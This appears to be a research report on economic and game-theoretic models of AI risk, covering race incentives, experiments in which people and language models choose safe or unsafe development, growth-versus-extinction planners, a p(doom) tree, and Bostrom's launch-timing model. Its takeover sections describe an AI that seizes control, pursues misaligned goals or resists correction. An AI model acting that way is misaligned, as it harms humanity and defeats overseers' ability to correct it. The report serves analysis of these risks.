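Tan's first remedy turns part of the shared loss into a private one. A regulator makes the leader liable for an extra amount if its AGI is unsafe. Only the leader owes this amount, so it doesn't cancel out, and the leader waits longer. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D would raise the threshold to the planner's. By this report's calculation, with S at zero, a liability of D would be enough to close the suicide region as Tan defines it, because rivals would then wait as long as a player without a rival.

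Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan wants the leader to post collateral beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty in the formula applies only if the system fails. By this report's calculation, a certain forfeit of only 2(1 − π)D would have the same effect, which is 40 instead of 200 in the example with D at 100. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral on the scale of global ruin, and considers liability most useful for severe but survivable failures. The formal model doesn't represent those failures separately, because it has a single disaster of size D.

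The second remedy is to share the prize. Under a "windfall clause", the winner agrees in advance to give others part of the gains from AGI, which raises S. The threshold for rivals is then I/((1 − 2S)π). In the example, the follower would have to receive 40% of the value to raise this threshold to the planner's when D is 100, and 49% when D is 1,000. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. The clause would be hard to enforce because it relies on the winner to pay, and Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else.

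Tan also argues that "warning shots", disasters well short of extinction, will not slow the race. Examples include a market crash caused by an AI trading system, or a model that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. Such an event would raise the players' estimate of D, but D cancels out. If each player thinks its own system is the safer one, a higher D would even speed them up. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to liability rules or prize-sharing.

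This claim follows from the model, not from a study of how governments reacted to past accidents, and it covers only one of the lessons players might draw from an accident. They might also conclude that failure is more likely. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold for rivals in the example would double from 12.5 to 25. Players might also think a frightened rival was more likely to hold back, and then D would again affect their decision. The developer responsible might also face lawsuits and lose customers, and these private losses don't cancel.

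### A game in which only the winner can suffer a setback

How people respond to a private risk is something researchers can test. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earned a payment, which depended on what the rival did:

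| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average length of nine. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Tied companies also faced this risk, each with a probability based on its own choices. A losing company faced no such risk and kept its payments from the rounds.

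In a nine-round game, two companies that always play Safe earn 59 units each. If both always play Unsafe, this report calculates that each can expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. There is hardly a dilemma at 10%, since both earn slightly more by racing. At the higher levels, both would earn more if they always played Safe, but each is tempted to play Unsafe once. A single Unsafe choice against a rival that always plays Safe wins the race and earns an expected 103 units at a maximum risk of 60%, and 99 at 90%.

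Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 participants. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers found no difference between the two higher levels in a preplanned comparison. One reason may be that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% hardly changes the reward for a single Unsafe choice.

The researchers added the 10% version later, and its higher rate of Unsafe play is only weak evidence that people respond to risk. South Africans made up 69% of participants in that version but 23% in the 60% version, and the difference in Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

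The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play when both players had just played Safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. These analyses were also exploratory, and the researchers chose them after the planned comparisons had found nothing.

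In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models in August 2026. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. The people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models were 17% for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4 nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

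Pham and colleagues also give rates by risk level for five of the models, with 20 players per model at each level. The human figures come from Fernández Domingos and Han and leave out the first round.

| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
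| 60% | 55.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk more consistently than the people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. For comparison, an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe play at the three risk levels. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as the people, but people's choices depended mostly on their rival's last move, which did little to predict GPT-5.4 nano's.

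It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The rates in the table therefore describe particular models under particular prompts, and are weak evidence of how an AI system would run a real company.

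Neither experiment included a version with shared loss, so their results don't show whether people or models would be more careful if a rival's failure hurt them too.

### What the loser gets when the winner fails

In the 2013 race model, Armstrong and colleagues give every team zero after a disaster. To compare this shared loss with a private one, suppose instead that when the winner's AI fails, the winner still gets zero but each loser gets b. The calculation is this report's own and assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

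Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, as before. Winning instead of a rival is now worth se − (1 − s)b. The first part is the advantage of owning a successful AI, and the second is what the team gives up by no longer being the bystander when the winner's AI fails. The cost of lower safety is still ε/n. Setting gain and cost equal gives

s = (μ/n + b)/(e + b)

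or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the results are:

| Loser's payoff after the winner fails (b) | Safety level | Chance of failure | Expected loss to the two teams together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared loss) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 0 |

Teams take more care when the loser benefits from the winner's failure, because coming second is then less bad. At b = 1, the loser ends up as well off as if it had won safely, for instance because it takes over the whole market. The chance of failure is one quarter, half what it is under shared loss, but the two teams' combined expected loss is zero because whatever one loses the other gains. Someone who compared only the probabilities would still count that quarter of futures as disasters.

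The loss in Fernández Domingos and Han's game is private in a weaker sense. A loser keeps its payments whether or not the winner has a setback, but it never gets the prize. In the notation of the 2013 model, its payoff is 1 − e in both cases, so b = 1 − e. Over nine rounds a loser earns between 5 and 17 units, roughly a tenth of what a successful winner gets, so e is about 0.9 and b about 0.1. Because a loser keeps so little at these values, making the loss private instead of shared lowers the chance of failure only slightly, from 44% to 40% with two teams and μ = 1.

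## Four chances behind one number: the Growiec and Prettner model

Economists who study AI risk often leave out the rivalry found in race models and imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for everyone. The planner decides how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. A single catastrophe probability should suit this setup, because the defence of using one requires a single decision-maker.

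### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) begins with a simple case. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to use it.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which Jones converts to about $250,000 for each remaining year, or six times average consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. It adds 10%, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and life is worth more in comparison. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the 10% gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, and the planner never uses the AI.

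The faster extra consumption loses value, the sooner the planner stops using the AI. Economists measure this loss of value with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. At θ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling. With θ = 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times its starting level, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

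In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk that Jones's planner would accept when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| θ | Growth rises to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

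When θ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. Longer lives are worth a much larger one, because living 200 years instead of 100 gives people twice as many years to enjoy.

Jones points out that this planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The planner measures severity only by the share of people who die and ignores whether humanity can recover. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because if 10% of people die, the survivors can rebuild.

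Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The optimal amount is smaller because spending is only partly effective. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

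Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. In the main case, giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

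### Four steps to doom

In both of these papers, everything that could go wrong is one event with one probability. Growiec and Prettner, whose paper dates from 2025 and whose latest revision is from April 2026, divide that probability into four:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period. This means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can.
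- p₂ is the chance that such an AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the chance that an AI which takes over is misaligned, with goals that conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible, so that it resists correction if those goals later turn out to be wrong.

Each of the last three is conditional on the steps before it, and guessing such chains of probabilities has its own pitfalls. Doom can come about in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, with probability p₁·p₂·p₃. Or it may be aligned at first, with probability p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃), and then fail for lack of correction, which multiplies that figure by p₄. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

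p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

There are also three ways to avoid doom. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, the economy grows much as before. If it arrives without taking over, growth is faster, but slow human decisions limit it. If it takes over and is both aligned and corrigible, the result is "cornucopia", in which the economy might grow by 20% to 30% a year for human benefit. The probability of cornucopia is p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·(1 − p₄).

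### Similar p(doom), different futures

Growiec and Prettner fill in the tree for nine positions in the AI debate, with values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates of p(doom). They made up the component values themselves, because they knew of no expert who had given any, and they ask readers not to attribute them to the people whose estimates appear alongside. Three of the positions have similar totals:

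| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the "Machines of Loving Grace" case, the probability of doom from an AI that is misaligned from the start is 1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The probability of doom from later failure is 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5%, so p(doom) is 19.5%. The next table gives the probability of every outcome, calculated for this report from the same values and rounded.

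| | Radically Agnostic | Machines of Loving Grace | Grok Will Know Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI without takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Cornucopia | 6% | 11% | 65% |
| Doom from an AI misaligned from the start | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Doom from an AI that fails later | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Total p(doom) | 19% | 20% | 15% |

These positions have similar values in the bottom row, but the chance of the best outcome is about ten times as high in the last column as in the first.

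The cases also need different safety work. By this report's calculation, halving the chance of takeover in the "Grok Will Know Better" case would cut p(doom) from 15% to 8%, but would also cut the chance of cornucopia from 65% to 32%. In the "Machines of Loving Grace" case, halving the chance of initial misalignment would cut p(doom) from 19.5% to 17.3%, while halving the chance that the AI resists correction would cut it to 14.3%.

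The tree also shows whether an intervention prevents doom or only postpones it. In a much more pessimistic position, "Chances Are Slim", p₃ and p₄ are both 90%. Suppose alignment research lowers p₃ to 80%. By this report's calculation, the chance of doom from initial misalignment falls by 8.6 percentage points, but the chance of later doom rises by 7.7, because most of the additional AIs that start out aligned still lead to doom later. The total chance of doom falls by less than one point, a tenth of the benefit a researcher would estimate by looking only at the moment of takeover.

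### How a takeover could go wrong

Growiec and Prettner describe five failure modes. In the simplest, the AI pursues something unrelated to human welfare and takes the energy and materials that people need to live. In another, the AI's goal is too narrow. It values only part of what people consume, so it has no reason to supply the rest, such as fresh water or breathable air. This failure may come late, because the AI might first need to invent a way to produce what it values without the things it doesn't value. In a third, the goal is too broad and includes something lethal, such as bacteria that are useful for producing energy but deadly to people.

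The other two failures necessarily take time. One is a build-up of side effects from rapid growth, such as pollution, the danger of a war or an engineered pandemic, or the loss of people's sense of purpose. A corrigible AI would notice the danger and spend more on safety, but one that fixed its goals too early might not, and the hazard would then keep rising with consumption. The other is that the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on machines they can neither understand nor repair.

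### How much risk the planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner find the largest acceptable risk by comparing two futures. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever, and total discounted utility is W₀. In cornucopia, consumption grows much faster, and the total is W. If a takeover carries a probability p of immediate extinction, its expected value is (1 − p)W, so the planner accepts any p below 1 − W₀/W. The table assumes 30% growth in cornucopia and a discount rate of 3% a year.

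| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and conclude that a planner would rarely want transformative AI unless it was almost perfectly safe. A few months earlier, Growiec (2026) used θ = 2 as the baseline in the slides for a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and put the limit on acceptable risk at one in 100,000. Both values of θ are within the range of published estimates, but the acceptable risk differs between them by a factor of more than 200.

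Later doom counts for less because of the discount rate. If the failure of an uncorrectable AI comes 50 years after takeover, the planner at θ = 1.5 accepts a 1.2% chance of it, about four times the limit for immediate doom. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 78% of the value of the whole future falls within the first 50 years, so delaying extinction by 50 years is worth 78% as much as preventing it. At 0.2%, the delay is worth only about 10% as much. (Both percentages are this report's own calculation and assume nearly constant utility over time.) How far safety work that only buys time should count as a success therefore depends on the discount rate, which has nothing to do with AI.

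Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises with consumption. If the hazard keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner with θ = 1.5 never accepts the AI. If it levels off, the planner accepts the AI only if the long-run hazard is at most about 0.009% a year.

### The price of safety

If people cannot stop AI development, the planner can still pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of cornucopia. They report results only for θ = 1, where utility is unbounded and the benefits of growth therefore look largest. At higher values the planner would refuse the AI or pay almost everything. With the same growth and discount rates as before, the results are:

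- 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction
- 93.9% if there is also a 10% chance of a later failure that causes extinction after 50 years
- 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years
- about 25% if the chances of immediate and later extinction are both only 1%

These shares sound less extreme in an economy that grows by 30% a year. By this report's calculation, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would always lag seven years behind the consumption they would otherwise have had. The shares are also upper limits, because the payment buys complete safety. Jones recommends spending much less, partly because the risk he considers is smaller and the spending would reduce it without eliminating it.

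Actual spending on AI safety is far below either figure. Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Paradox of Doom* that this is partly because the threat of extinction makes people more impatient. The more likely extinction seems, the less reason they have to invest in protecting the future.

### Why the acceptable risk is so low

The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Utility in their model is zero at subsistence and rises towards a ceiling as consumption grows. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence (this report's inference). That number is close to an American's annual consumption in dollars, so they may in effect have set subsistence at one dollar a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans today live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries.

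When consumption is 47,000 times subsistence and θ = 1.5, utility is already at 99.5% of its ceiling. Even unlimited growth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so the planner will accept almost no risk to get AI. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six.

This report repeated the calculation with a year of life worth six years' consumption and everything else unchanged. The largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 16%, and at θ = 2 it rises from 0.001% to 8%. Willingness to pay changes much less. At θ = 1, people would give up 80% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk, down from 87.5%. The case for spending heavily on safety is therefore much stronger than the case for refusing transformative AI even when the risk is very small.

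Growiec and Prettner compare these limits with published estimates of p(doom), but the limits apply to a world in which AI takes over, whereas p(doom) also covers worlds in which it doesn't. The next table converts the three positions, again by this report's own calculation. The last row gives the equivalent probability of immediate extinction for a planner with θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and a year of life worth six years' consumption, assuming later failures come after 50 years.

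| | Radically Agnostic | Machines of Loving Grace | Grok Will Know Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Chance of doom if AI takes over | 75% | 65% | 19% |
| Equivalent chance of immediate extinction | 56% | 38% | 12% |

With a limit of 16%, this planner would accept a takeover in the "Grok Will Know Better" case and refuse it in the other two, although the three p(doom) figures differ by less than five percentage points. At the original limit of 0.28%, the planner would refuse all three.

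### What the tree still merges

The tree assigns a value of zero to both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The difference between them matters if people could survive a takeover, a possibility Christiano allows for by estimating takeover and mass death separately. But Growiec and Prettner's utility function cannot measure how bad disempowerment would be, because it depends only on consumption. If an AI ruled humanity for ever but kept everyone at today's standard of living, utility at θ = 1.5 would be 99.5% of the maximum (this report's calculation, using their starting consumption). People who value freedom would rate that outcome lower. Setting it to zero is a reasonable way to reflect their view, but it is a judgement that Growiec and Prettner add to the model rather than derive from it.

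The tree also leaves out AI risks that don't involve a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including accidents and deliberate misuse would raise the total. Jones's estimate of how much to spend, by contrast, covers both a superintelligence that escapes human control and people who use AI to create a deadly virus. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones compared AI to a red button within reach of eight billion people.

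Misuse could also come earlier than takeover. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth takes off only after AI has automated almost every task, while an attacker needs to break only one weak link, such as a virology laboratory or the financial system. The danger from misuse might therefore arrive well before the wealth that is supposed to justify the risk.

Of the three positions, adding this risk would raise p(doom) most in the "Machines of Loving Grace" case, because it relies most on people staying in control and so is most exposed to what they might do with that control. If there were a 5% chance of a permanent catastrophe whenever transformative AI arrives without taking over, p(doom) would rise by 3.5 percentage points in that case, to 23%, but by only about one point in the other two, by this report's calculation.

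Finally, takeover is irreversible in this model. Growiec and Prettner argue that AI capabilities will grow so much faster than human ones that people could never regain control. This is plausible for an AI that keeps improving, but less so for one that stops working. They concede that such a breakdown may or may not be an existential threat, since survivors might rebuild, perhaps from a primitive level of technology. The formula still counts every failure of an uncorrectable AI as doom. In the "Machines of Loving Grace" case, these later failures make up more than half of p(doom). If people had an even chance of recovering from them, p(doom) would fall from 19.5% to 14.3%, the same drop as from halving the chance that the AI resists correction.

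## When to launch: Bostrom's model of risk that falls with waiting

Growiec and Prettner's planner can accept transformative AI or refuse it. If safety research makes AI less dangerous every year, the planner can also wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote the 2013 race model, asks how long to wait. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime whom it might have saved.

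In the working paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. This restriction is unusual for him, because his earlier work helped establish the idea that preventing extinction matters mainly because of future generations. He postpones the impersonal analysis, which would also count everyone who might live in the future.

### Where the 97% comes from

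In the simplest version, people launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

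(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Halving the 1,400 years would lower the threshold only to 94%. If success gave people just 60 years instead of 40, however, the threshold would be 33%.

The calculation assumes that a failure kills everyone immediately. Suppose instead that it leaves people with y years of life, while success gives them L years. Launching then raises life expectancy when x is below (L − 40)/(L − y). The table gives this report's own calculation of the threshold.

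| Years of life left after a failure | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |

In the last row, a failed launch does no harm, so any chance of success makes launching worthwhile. When the prize is 1,400 years, the severity of failure hardly matters, because people would risk their 40 years at almost any odds. When the prize is smaller, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much harm a failure does.

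Bostrom touches on severity in the paper's conclusion. The 97% refers to the probability of extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people who die. The tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill everyone. If misalignment were certain and killed half of humanity, the average person would still gain if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 700 years. But if the survivors lived only their ordinary 40 years, the average would fall to 20. The 100% figure therefore depends on at least some people getting life-extending medicine from an AI that does not share human goals.

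### How long to wait

Now let the risk of a failed launch, p, shrink at a rate k as safety research advances, while people die of ordinary causes at a rate m. The years before the launch are worth little compared with the 1,400 after it, so we can ignore them and consider only a person's chance of living until the launch and then surviving it.

Suppose people postpone the launch by a short time dt. A fraction m·dt of them die in the meantime, and each of these would have had a chance 1 − p of surviving an immediate launch, so the cost is m(1 − p)dt. The benefit is that the risk falls by kp·dt. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

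p = m/(k + m).

If the risk starts at p₀, reaching this level takes ln(p₀/p)/k years. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to an m of 0.025. With a starting risk of 50%, this report calculates:

| Rate k at which risk shrinks | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Chance of living to the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (63% a year) | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |
| 0.1 (about 10% a year) | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
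| 0.01 (1% a year) | 71% | None | 50% |

The optimal wait is longest at moderate rates of progress. When k is 1, the risk soon falls so low that further waiting gains little. When k is 0.01, the first year of waiting would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points lost to deaths in that year (2.5% of people would die, each of whom would have had an even chance of surviving a launch). When k is 0.1, the first year's gain is about 5 points, and the yearly gain exceeds the loss until the ninth year. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.3 years.

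Bostrom's exact formula also counts the years before the launch, which makes the waits slightly longer. These are some of the paper's results, with the starting risk across the top:

| Risk shrinks each year by | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
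| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years in the top right corner, which is a misprint for 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model for a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, found the error, and the formula also gives 31.4.

A more serious problem is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. It gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply towards the end. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% a year of a world population of 8.2 billion. That rate would rise as the people now alive aged, so 1% may be a fair guess for the next two decades. By this report's calculation, lowering the death rate m to 1% would lengthen the wait at k = 0.1 from 9 years to 17, and the planner would launch at a risk of 9% instead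 of 20%.

### The same formula with humanity in place of individuals

Binder published a simpler model in 2021, which Bostrom cites as earlier work. It leads to the same formula, but Binder's planner maximises the chance that humanity as a whole reaches a good future, so the hazard m is the yearly risk that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes humanity out. If that risk is 0.1% a year and k is 0.1, the planner should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, this takes 39 years.

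Bostrom's planner would launch the same technology after 9 years, at a risk of 20%. The two planners can agree on every fact about AI, including p(doom) and how fast it is falling, yet accept risks that differ by a factor of 20, because Bostrom's planner counts individual deaths and the other counts only extinction.

Even Binder's planner launches eventually, because a constant background hazard makes extinction certain in the long run. Binder also pointed out that a new safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely by prompting a launch that would not otherwise have happened. A government or company that cares mostly about its own survival has a higher m than humanity does, so it will launch at a higher level of risk. The technique might reduce the danger enough for such an actor to launch, but not enough for the launch to be good for humanity.

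### Impatience, quality of life and the worse off

The calculations so far have counted a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year would value an expected 1,400 years of life as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years as much as 18. By this report's calculation, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as today's, that threshold would rise to 72%.

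Bostrom adds these changes one at a time, followed by a mild degree of risk aversion, under which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With a starting risk of 50%, the waits are:

| Risk shrinks each year by | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
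| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That is true when safety improves quickly, but in the top row the advice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years, then back to launching now. By Bostrom's formula, no improvement in living conditions would reduce the wait in the middle row with 3% discounting below 3.6 years, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching that better life.

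Discounting can favor either a later or an earlier launch. Impatient people prefer to wait if life after the launch is only longer, because they care less about the extra centuries, but they want to launch sooner if that life is also much better.

The best time to launch depends partly on how long a person has left to live. By this report's calculation, at k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait twelve and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 14%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worse off should favour an earlier launch. He doesn't calculate how much earlier.

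This argument depends on what makes someone worse off. If a full life lasts about seventy years and further years add little, the young are worse off because they may not reach seventy, and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that old age seems less worth prolonging today because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but it doesn't show how they would value another thousand.

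### Why the pause should come late

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 26% after 1.3 years, but only to 20% after another five (this report's calculation). Bostrom finds that the best pause in this case lasts 1.3 years.

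Waiting reduces the risk less before AGI exists than after. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. A planner who could skip those five years would do so, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Keeping to the original schedule would reduce the risk to 20%, but more people would die before the launch. Bostrom's advice is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

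The advice depends on the assumed rates of progress, which Bostrom chose to illustrate a plausible pattern. If researchers learned as much from today's models as from the final system, a pause after AGI would lose its special advantage. Waiting would also do less harm if medicine cut death rates before the launch. If they fell to the level Bostrom expects afterwards, the best pause in the first scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

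Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The planner then launches early if the tests go well and late if they don't, which is always at least a little better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing delays the launch by a year and a half on average and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. All this evidence has to arrive before the launch, because the model doesn't include lesser failures that people could learn from.

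Bostrom also gives practical reasons to avoid an early pause. People might think it pointless and refuse a later one, work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He sees fewer dangers in a pause by a single developer that is ahead of its rivals, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the leading developer's current lead at only a few months, which would often be too short even for the 1.3 years in the example. Judging by the race models, developers might not use that lead for safety at all.

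### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Critics on the forum made the same point, and one compared the person-affecting view to a sociopath's. Bostrom did not endorse the view all things considered, but replied that it may be one part of a more plausible moral outlook and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than about all possible future people.

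The reader who found the misprint also tested how much this matters. With a starting risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person should wait 8 months and can then expect to live 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait 11 years. By this report's calculation, the longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Someone willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

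This test is a strong objection to the short waits because the people in it still put most of the weight on their own lives. How much people would give up is uncertain. One participant in the forum discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people who were asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that nearly any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children.

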